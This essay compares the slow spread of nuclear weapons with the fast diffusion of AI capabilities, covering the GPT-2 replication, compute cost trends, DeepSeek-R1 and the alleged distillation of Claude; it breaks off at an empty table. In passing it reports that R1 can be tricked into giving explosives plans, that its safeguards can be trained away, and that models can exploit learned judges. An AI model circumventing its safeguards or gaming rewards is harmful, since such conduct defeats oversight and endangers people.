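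The United States knew about much of this but still gave Pakistan large amounts of aid for most of the 1980s, because it needed help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. American analysts had warned in 1966 that the superpowers "may not be prepared to give nonproliferation priority over other policy objectives", a warning Lavoy singles out as particularly insightful. Pakistan could probably build a weapon by the late 1980s, and it tested several in 1998.

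Khan's network then sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2003 American and allied authorities intercepted a shipment of parts on its way to Libya, which soon gave up its program. Yusuf considers outside help a major factor in the long-term spread of nuclear weapons, and notes that in recent decades it has come from newer nuclear states such as Pakistan and North Korea as well as from the superpowers. Secrecy among the leading states does less to limit the spread once a newer nuclear state is willing to sell.

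Pakistan took about a decade to go from stolen centrifuge designs to probably having a bomb. Khan could copy the drawings quickly, but Pakistan still had to build thousands of centrifuges and run them for years.

### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Kennedy gave his warning to get a treaty, and that August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed one that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. After China's test in 1964, President Lyndon Johnson appointed a Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which told him that a major American effort "has promise of success in halting or retarding" the spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed. Lavoy argues that proliferation slowed considerably because of the priority Johnson gave to curbing it. If he is right, the forecasts were wrong partly because they prompted efforts to prevent the spread, so their failure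 doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

The intelligence estimate of June 1963 is evidence against giving the warnings too much credit. Before any of these treaties existed, it forecast little proliferation because most of the capable countries had weak motives to build nuclear weapons. It added that the number of nuclear states could rise quickly if existing restraints stopped working. The warnings probably helped keep those restraints in place, especially in West Germany and Japan, but they didn't create most of them.

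When people expect nuclear weapons to spread, every country that abstains can also look like a policy success. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and officials have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", a picture of nuclear history that limits which policies they can imagine. On Pelopidas's account, a country like Canada is hardly a case of prevention.

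### The harm so far

The United States, which built nuclear weapons first, is the only country to have used them in war. The 1963 estimate also anticipated the weakest-link problem, warning that accidental explosions would become more likely as more countries acquired nuclear weapons, partly because safety measures are expensive and "temptingly easy to dispense with". No accidental nuclear explosion is known to have happened. Some of the best-documented close calls involved American weapons, as in 1961, when a U.S. bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over North Carolina.

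This record is only partly reassuring. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that past proliferation did more damage than the absence of nuclear use suggests, and that people underestimate future dangers because they misread that history. The record also covers eighty years with at most nine nuclear states, so it can't show what would have happened with 25.

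### Are AI chips like enriched uranium?

People who want to govern AI through its hardware often compare advanced chips with enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes many specialized chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centers that use as much electricity as a town. A government can therefore count the chips, restrict their sale (as the United States does through export controls) or inspect the data centers. Tracking chips, like tracking uranium, would show who is able to build something dangerous and give others some warning.

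The comparison holds for training a model but not for what happens afterwards. Every bomb contains its own uranium, so ten bombs need about ten times as much as one. A trained model's weights are a file, which anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost and run on far fewer chips than the training took. Pakistan still had years of enrichment ahead of it after Khan stole centrifuge designs, whereas someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. South Africa's disarmament also has no equivalent for open-weight models, because once a developer releases one, no inspector can confirm that every copy is gone.

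A simple bomb takes about as much fissile material now as it did in 1945, and North Korea, a poor country, did not test one until 2006. The compute needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls every year as methods improve. If, hypothetically, it fell to a third of its previous level each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would match the leader's current capability in a little over four years without buying more chips. A limit on chips would therefore have to tighten continually to keep the same capability out of reach.

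The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be demand. The analysts of 1963 expected countries such as Sweden and India to develop nuclear energy to the point where they could build a weapon, but building one would take a separate decision. Most governments that reached that point decided they were better off without the bomb. An AI developer may face no such decision, because the skills that make a general model valuable to a programmer can also make it useful to someone breaking into computers. A company can reach a dangerous level of capability while trying only to improve its product, and it has strong commercial reasons to keep going.

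Nuclear weapons spread slowly mainly because few governments wanted them. AI developers very much want more capable models, so the slow spread of nuclear weapons is a poor guide to how fast AI capabilities will spread. The nuclear case still supports controlling a scarce input to gain time, and it shows that not everyone who can build something will.

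## GPT-2 to GPT-4: how many organizations followed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. This was the first time a developer had withheld a large language model for safety reasons. Two graduate students published a copy about six months later. OpenAI's later models cost far more to train, but eleven other organizations had trained models on the scale of GPT-4 by mid-2025, little more than two years after it came out.

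### OpenAI withholds GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 8 million web pages. It had more than ten times as many parameters as its predecessor. Given the opening of a text on a familiar subject such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable continuation about half the time. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed ways people could misuse the model, including misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI published a research paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset.

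OpenAI didn't expect this to stop anyone for long. It wrote that some researchers could already reproduce its results, and that it hoped to limit how many did so at first, giving the field time for discussion. It called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it settled on a *staged release*, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each.

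| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

### The copies

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. At first the followers were cautious too. Hugging Face, a language software company, adopted a staged release, as did the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington with a similar model called Grover. The startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator. An undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, who said he had no funding, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish a full-size copy on July 1 unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. When OpenAI released its third version of GPT-2 in August, nobody had published a full-size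 model, and the company concluded that coordination was difficult but possible.

The coordination broke down within days. Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a full-size copy later that month. They had never worked on language models before. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain that they adapted Grover's code, kept most of its settings, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, as OpenAI had done. Google provided the computing, which would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices. They wrote to OpenAI several times with technical questions but couldn't clarify the details. Their copy still predicted text about as well as the original on most standard tests.

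Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who replicated GPT-2 in 2019, argued that withholding the model made sense only if it was hard to copy, and they had shown that it was easy. They also thought defenders needed large language models, because these were the best tools for recognizing machine-written text.

This has the form of the unilateralist's curse. Several groups could have published the model and chose not to, but it became public as soon as one group judged differently. It counts as a case of the curse only if publishing did harm.

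### Did anyone misuse it?

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on November 5, 2019, according to Synced (2019), an AI news site. Larger models had come out since August, and OpenAI said it was completing its staged release mainly as an example for future developers. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

OpenAI's research partners had tried to find out how bad misuse of GPT-2 could be. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The full model scored 6.91, the half-size version 6.72 and the next smaller one 6.07, so releasing the largest model added little to what was already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, showing that extremists could do the same.

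OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's output, but judged it too unreliable to use alone. If one article in a hundred is machine-written and a detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly, then out of 10,000 articles it will flag 95 machine-written ones and 495 written by people. About five out of six flagged articles will therefore have been written by people.

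The difficulty of detection also weakens the finding about misuse, because a propagandist who used GPT-2 well might have left little evidence. But if there was no serious misuse, OpenAI's restraint can't explain its absence after August, since a full-size copy was already public. The likelier explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. The nine months produced some research on detection, and OpenAI's report, according to MIT Technology Review, found both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. However, GPT-2's release didn't test whether a staged release can contain a dangerous model.

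### GPT-3 and GPT-4

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. It cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, by an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite. OpenAI kept the weights and sold access through its own service. AI21 Labs announced a model of similar size, Jurassic-1, in August 2021, and DeepMind described a larger one, Gopher, that December. Meta began sharing its replica, OPT-175B, with researchers in May 2022. In July an international group of researchers called BigScience put a slightly larger model, BLOOM, online for anyone to download. The public therefore waited about two years for a downloadable model of GPT-3's size, compared with six months for GPT-2. (A model of the same size isn't necessarily as capable.)

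GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. *Large-Scale AI Models*, by the research organization Epoch AI, counts 5 models known to have passed 10²³ FLOP by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024, with another 94 that probably passed it. The first two, in 2017, were DeepMind programs that played the board game Go.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It reportedly cost up to $100 million, and it was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that line. Grouped by developer, they give a better idea of how many organizations followed:

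| Developer | First model on the list | Announced | Models listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-4 | March 2023 | 8 |
| Inflection AI (US) | Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 2 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 6 |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-4 | January 2024 | 2 |
| Mistral AI (France) | Mistral Large | February 2024 | 2 |
| Anthropic (US) | Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 5 |
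| Aramco (Saudi Arabia) | Metabrain | March 2024 | 1 |
| NVIDIA (US) | Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 1 |
| Meta (US) | Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 2 |
| xAI (US) | Grok-2 | August 2024 | 2 |
| ByteDance (China) | Doubao-pro | 2024 | 1 |
| Huawei (China) | Pangu Ultra | April 2025 | 1 |

Six organizations followed OpenAI within a year and eleven within about two. Three companies account for 19 of the 33 models, so a count of models makes the field look more crowded than it is. The table also includes developers that have since fallen behind. Inflection AI largely stopped competing in March 2024, when Microsoft hired two of its three founders and most of its staff.

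Many of these entries are educated guesses, because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch labels nine of its estimates as high-precision and ten as speculative. Where it had no better evidence, it inferred a model's compute from its test scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch tried it on models whose compute was known. Epoch also could not rule out that another 22 models belong on the list. Three of the 33 models listed generate video and aren't really rivals to GPT-4.

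A list based on compute can also miss followers, because a developer with better methods can match GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek, a Chinese company known for training its models cheaply, isn't on the list.

The number has probably grown a good deal since then. The European Union's AI Act uses the same 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic" risks. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to cross it within months.

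### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Better chips and methods make training cheaper. In 2022, for example, DeepMind found that many language models were too large for the amount of text their developers had used, so a smaller model trained on more text could do better with the same compute.

The two gains multiply. If hardware improves by a factor h each year and algorithms by a factor a, a training run that costs C₀ today will cost

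C = C₀ / (h × a)ᵗ

after t years. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, according to Pilz and colleagues, which makes h about 1.4. A common estimate for a is 3. The same capability then gets 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 times cheaper every year. A run that costs $100 million, about as much as GPT-4, would cost about $24 million after one year, $5.7 million after two and $1.4 million after three.

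Estimates of a vary enormously. In December 2025 Epoch AI put it at about 6, but considered anything from 1 to 50 possible. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, estimated 16 to 60. With the same hardware trend, the $100 million run would then cost:

| Yearly gain from algorithms | After one year | After two years | After three years |
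|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Epoch's low end) | $71 million | $51 million | $36 million |
| 3 | $24 million | $5.7 million | $1.4 million |
| 6 (Epoch's central estimate) | $12 million | $1.4 million | $170,000 |
| 16 (MIRI's low end) | $4.5 million | $200,000 | $8,900 |
| 50 (Epoch's high end) | $1.4 million | $20,000 | $290 |
| 60 (MIRI's high end) | $1.2 million | $14,000 | $170 |

If a leader withholds a dangerous model, how long that delays others depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. A developer with $1 million could train an equivalent model after about three years if algorithms improve threefold a year, after one year if they improve at the top of MIRI's range, and after almost fourteen years if only chips improve.

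### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers use "algorithmic efficiency" to mean several things. The factor of 3 is close to what earlier studies found by measuring how well models predict text. Estimates based on test scores tend to be higher, because they also include gains from later stages of training, which barely affect text prediction but make a model much better at answering questions or writing code. Some developers also choose training data that resembles the tests, which raises scores more than general ability.

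Estimates also differ in whose progress they describe. Some measure how much a leading developer's methods improve in a year. Others, such as MIRI's, measure how much less compute is needed a year after the leader by the successful imitator using the least compute. Estimates of the second kind should be higher, because the imitator knows that the goal is achievable, has often read about the methods, and may be able to train on a stronger model's answers. They are also more relevant for predicting when followers will arrive.

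Measurement error also helps to explain a range as wide as 1 to 50. If two models' compute estimates are each off by a factor of 2.2 in opposite directions, the ratio between them is off by a factor of almost 5. Over a single year, that error is as large as the effect researchers are trying to measure.

The actual cost of matching older models has fallen more slowly than most of these estimates imply. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, spent about $73 training a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. Training GPT-2 had cost about $43,000 in 2019. As Willison (2026) reports, that is a 600-fold reduction in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, from hardware and algorithms combined. At 4.2-fold a year the cost would have fallen to less than $2, and at Epoch's central estimate to about a cent. In 2022 the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for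 a tenth of the original cost. If so, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell about 3.2-fold a year over two years, which is also slower than 4.2-fold.

The higher estimates could still be right despite these cases. Costs may fall fastest in the first year or two after a new capability appears, when many companies are trying to match it, then more slowly once the easy savings are gone and few people care. But it would be a mistake to project a sixtyfold yearly gain over many years. A developer estimating how long its lead will last has more reason to worry about the high rates in the short run than in the long run.

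The formula also covers only the final training run, leaving out salaries, data and failed experiments. A developer with enough money for the chips may still lack the engineers to use them.

### More followers, but few leaders

Cheaper training helps everyone, including the leader. In Pilz and colleagues' model, the access effect lets companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals, reach a given capability, while the performance effect lets the leader keep getting better models for the same money.

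In practice, the leaders also spend more each year. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the growth in spending on large training runs at 2.4 times a year. Suppose a leader spends $100 million on a run today and multiplies that by 2.4 each year, while a follower always spends $10 million. If training gets 4.2 times cheaper each year, the follower needs about 1.6 years to match the leader's current model. By then the leader is spending 41 times as much as the follower, up from ten times. Later models take the follower longer to match, and the one the leader trains two years from now will take about 2.8 years from its release.

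The follower therefore eventually passes every fixed level of capability but falls further behind the frontier. Only developers that can multiply their spending every year stay close to the leader.

Leaders can also slow followers, though not stop them, by keeping their discoveries secret. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods, which the students at Brown relied on, but it published almost none for GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues expect such knowledge to spread mainly through leaks, employees who change jobs, and independent discoveries at other laboratories.

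The record of the early 2020s fits this account. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) counts 9 notable models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP by the end of 2021 and 54 by the end of 2023. Over the same period, the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run fell from 19 a year to 11.

### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Kumar and Manning also forecast both numbers. The table shows their median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets:

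| Year | Total above 10²⁵ FLOP at year's end | Total above 10²⁶ FLOP at year's end | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The first two columns are running totals, which can't fall, while the last counts only new models. The contrast remains when only new models are counted. The median forecast implies 22 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 48 in 2028, but the number near the frontier hardly changes.

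To get these figures, Kumar and Manning projected how much compute the world will use for AI, growing about 4.1 times a year. They assigned 30% to 40% of that compute to training models for release, and divided this share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. In 2023, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest.

This explains why the number of developers near the frontier stays small in their forecast. If the largest training run uses half of all training compute, at most two developers can do a run that size. If it uses 5%, up to twenty can. Growth in total compute doesn't raise this limit, because the largest run grows along with the total. The number therefore stays stable largely because they assume that the largest run's share will stay within its historical range. It could change a lot if investors lost faith in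 all but one or two companies, or if governments paid for many national projects.

Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% intervals. The test is weak because they had fitted the method to data that included those years. They also note that their data cover only notable models, so the true totals are probably higher, especially well below the frontier.

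Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method but forecast similar numbers, with about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch also reports more uncertainty about the frontier, with 11 models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030 in its median scenario, 3 in its conservative scenario, and 56 in its aggressive one.

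None of these forecasts is for the number of organizations. Epoch's 33 models came from 12 developers, an average of almost three each. If that ratio held, 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 would mean about 60 developers, while 15 models near the frontier would mean five or six. The estimate of 60 could easily be too low, since new developers tend to start with a single model.

The type of danger determines which of the two numbers matters. A model that can help an amateur make a pathogen can still do so after better models exist, so the risk grows with each organization that reaches that level. A model that is good at breaking into computers may become less dangerous once defenders have something better, in which case the few developers near the frontier matter most. Pilz and colleagues suggest that a joint pause is likely to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability. Sixty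 companies probably wouldn't agree to one, though five or six might. The GPT-2 episode shows that a single group can end the delay by publishing its own copy.

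## DeepSeek-R1: how long a lead lasted

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, and kept its training method secret. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which scored about as well as the full version of o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published its method and let anyone download R1's weights. OpenAI's lead had lasted a little over four months, about half the time between GPT-4 and the first rival model of similar scale.

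### What OpenAI revealed

The announcement, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), disclosed the general idea. OpenAI had used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes successful attempts more likely. It applied this to the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the earlier model GPT-4o averaged 9%, o1-preview 45%, and the full o1, then unreleased, 74%. A chart showed that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each problem.

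OpenAI didn't publish the algorithm, training problems or amount of compute behind o1. It also showed users a summary of the model's chain of thought instead of the raw version. Its stated reasons for this included user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring the unaltered reasoning, for example for signs that a model was manipulating its user. The commercial reason was sound, because a competitor that could record o1's reasoning could have trained on it. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* says R1's training later showed that a limited number of reasoning examples can turn an ordinary model into a competent reasoner.

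OpenAI offered o1-preview to ChatGPT users from the first day, rather than withholding the capability for safety reasons as it had with GPT-2. The episode is therefore evidence about how long a secret method protects a lead.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3, a general language model it had released in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), which reduces the computing needed to train and run it. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens of text, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

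DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known results and programming problems with tests that the code must pass. DeepSeek didn't use a second neural network to judge these answers, because a model can learn to exploit that network's flaws and earn high scores for bad work.

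The algorithm is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to the same question, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which changes nothing here if all 16 answers have it.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = +1.73 and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.43 = −0.58. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the correct ones more likely and answers like the wrong ones less likely. If only one answer had been correct, it would have scored +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. To keep the model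 from changing too abruptly, training also caps the effect of a single update and penalizes drifting far from a recent copy of the model.

If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to solve the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a base model that sometimes gets the answer right. Epoch AI thinks building a good, cheap base model is most of the difficulty in making this method work.

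DeepSeek repeated the procedure for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. R1-Zero's average on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although DeepSeek had given it no worked examples in this phase. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly wrote "wait" before rechecking a step. But R1-Zero started from V3, whose training data contained a lot of mathematics and code. DeepSeek acknowledges that some of the web pages in that data held answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says it didn't include them on purpose.

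R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek used R1-Zero to produce training examples for a more polished model, which it built in four stages. The last column gives the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers users would prefer.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 77.9% | 24.7% |
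| R1, stage 1 | Trained V3's base model on thousands of readable reasoning examples, many adapted from R1-Zero | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning, with a reward for keeping to one language | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, stage 3 | Trained V3's base model on 600,000 reasoning examples, mostly correct answers from stage 2, and 200,000 on writing and other tasks | 78.1% | 62.1% |
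| R1, final | Reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The extra stages made R1 far more pleasant to use but hardly better at mathematics than R1-Zero. A follower that wanted only the reasoning ability could have stopped after the first and simplest step.

### Three costs that people confused

R1 made DeepSeek famous within days. Its app was soon getting about 300,000 downloads a day, roughly as many as Anthropic's Claude app had in the whole previous month, according to *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store*. According to 80,000 Hours, the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Much of the alarm came from the belief that DeepSeek had built R1 for $6 million.

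That figure was for V3. Its full training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek hadn't yet published the cost of turning V3 into R1. It did so with the peer-reviewed version of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in Nature that September.

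| Expense | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training V3 | 2,788,000 | $5.6 million |
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Experiments, failed runs, staff, buying chips | Not published | Not published |

The added training therefore cost $294,000, about 5% as much as V3. In January Epoch AI had estimated about $1 million. Based on its reading of DeepSeek's earlier work, it had assumed that each training step used 65,536 answers, but the real number was 512. Other errors must have partly offset this one, since the estimate was only about three times too high.

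The $294,000 figure caused new confusion because articles such as ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared it with big technology companies' total spending on AI. But Epoch AI found that final training runs made up a minority of research computing costs at all three companies it compared, two of them Chinese. DeepSeek also trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. At a hypothetical $30,000 per chip, buying that cluster would cost $61 million, about eleven times the cost of the V3 run.

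Compute is a better basis for comparison than these prices. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1 at 4 × 10²⁵, ten times as much. It calls the o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate" because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o and that reinforcement learning added little compute. The R1 figure is more reliable because V3's main training run took about 6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so even a large error in the estimate for reinforcement learning would barely change the total.

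Part of the tenfold difference comes from timing. GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. If algorithms improve threefold a year, seven months of progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 1.9. If they improve sixfold, the factor is about 2.8. Either rate would leave DeepSeek with a real advantage in efficiency, if the estimate for o1 is roughly right.

### Is knowing that it works most of the secret?

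One explanation for the short lead is that OpenAI revealed the most valuable piece of information when it showed that the method worked. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it is possible and put much more effort into it. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of o1, sometimes using several times less compute. DeepSeek showed a preview of R1 on its website in November 2024, ten weeks after o1-preview.

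Suppose a laboratory has ten promising ideas, of which exactly one works, and needs three months to test each. If it tests them one at a time, it would find the right one after 16.5 months on average. If a competitor's product reveals which idea works, the laboratory would need only three months, saving 13.5 months on average. The competitor doesn't have to publish anything or lose any employees.

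The same argument applies to a developer that withholds a dangerous model. If it announces what the model can do, it tells followers that the goal is achievable and perhaps which approach to try. Complete secrecy would protect the result better, but it would also leave outside defenders without warning.

DeepSeek probably saved less time than the hypothetical laboratory, because it was already working on the right idea. It had introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview, and used it to train a small model that beat much larger open-weight models at mathematics. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough either, tracing its division into specialized "experts" to machine translation systems from 2020. OpenAI's announcement gave DeepSeek a reason to try GRPO on its best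 model, but DeepSeek might have done so anyway, perhaps a few months later.

There are other cases of fast imitation. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a later version of the protein program, within seven months of its release. But people are more likely to remember fast imitation than slow. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can build the machines that make the most advanced chips, even though everyone knows the machines work. A demonstration helps imitators most when their main obstacle is not knowing what to try, and much less when it is equipment, as it was for the countries that wanted an atomic bomb after 1945.

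OpenAI had shown that reasoning models were possible, and DeepSeek then made them even easier to imitate by publishing its training method and a finished model. It also used R1's training examples to improve six smaller open-weight models. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME, close to the score OpenAI had reported for the full o1 in September.

R1's release also left its safety largely up to its users. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that users can trick the model into producing plans for making explosives, and that further training can undo its safeguards. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and rated it higher only when combined with a separate risk control system, which anyone who downloads R1 can leave out. No catastrophe is known to have followed, but R1 probably wasn't capable enough to cause one.

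### A match with an older model

Skeptics had good reasons to think that R1 overstated how close DeepSeek was to the frontier. DeepSeek compared it with the version of o1 from December 17, 2024, using OpenAI's published scores because it had trouble accessing o1 from China. These are six of the results:

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
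| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider (editing existing code) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (factual knowledge) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI looked at all the tests with scores for both models and found o1 ahead in six of eleven comparisons. That count understates o1's lead, because R1 never led by more than 2.5 percentage points, while o1 led by eight on Aider and 17 on SimpleQA. Developers also tend to publish the tests that suit them. Epoch AI thought o1 was probably still the better model overall, but not by much. It estimated at the time that DeepSeek's methods were about six months behind those of the leading American companies.

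By then o1 was no longer OpenAI's best model. The company had announced its successor, o3, in December. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, OpenAI said it trained o3 with ten times as much reasoning compute as o1.

DeepSeek also caught up at a time when compute mattered unusually little. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so a run costing a few hundred thousand dollars could produce a large improvement. If each further step costs ten times as much, the next still costs only $2.9 million, but the third costs $294 million. A company with few chips can afford the first version of a new method but may fall behind as others scale it up.

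Epoch AI doubts that imitation can make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving meanwhile. OpenAI can also read DeepSeek's papers and use their ideas with far more chips.

A US government evaluation found larger gaps than DeepSeek's own comparison had. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, reported on tests of R1, its updated version and the newer V3.1. The best American model beat them on almost every test, with the largest gaps in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek had already written that R1 was not much better than V3 at software engineering, and that it had done little reinforcement learning in that area because the tests took too long to run.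 DeepSeek had compared R1 with o1, but the government evaluation measured the distance to the frontier at that date by including newer American models such as GPT-5.

### After R1

*Assembly of Experts* (2025) lists DeepSeek's updates to V3 in March 2025 and R1 in May. In December 2025, DeepSeek released V3.2 and claimed that it performed about as well on reasoning as GPT-5, which had come out in August. The gap was again about four months, so R1 was not a one-time success. But DeepSeek conceded that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. R1 had shown the same weakness on SimpleQA.

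DeepSeek had not overtaken the American companies by late 2026, and other Chinese developers had caught up with it. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model for cyber tasks that October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. 80,000 Hours puts China's best models about six and a half months behind the American ones and says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power.

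These results are evidence against the claim that R1 had erased the American lead. They are also evidence that R1 was more than a lucky match with an old model, since Chinese developers have stayed within several months of the frontier for almost two years. Whether it matters more that the lead has lasted or that it is short depends on the danger. A company that wants to keep the best model can be fairly comfortable with a lasting six-month lead. But if it withholds a model because of a specific dangerous ability, others may have that ability half a year later.

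Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that China's computing power should put its models about 13 months behind the leading ones, twice the actual lag. 80,000 Hours attributes the difference to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one.

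## Distillation of Claude and other routes by which know-how spreads

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude and training their own models on them. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives a follower part of a leader's capability even if the leader publishes neither its methods nor its weights. Followers also read the leader's papers, hire its staff, steal its secrets, build on open releases and find ways to use American chips. In the autumn of 2026, American companies and the US government tried to restrict distillation and access to chips.

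### The accusations

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it also barred companies under Chinese control elsewhere, at a cost in revenue it put in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*. The three developers got access anyway through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 false accounts at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks the exchanges down by company:

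| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What it collected |
|---|---|---|
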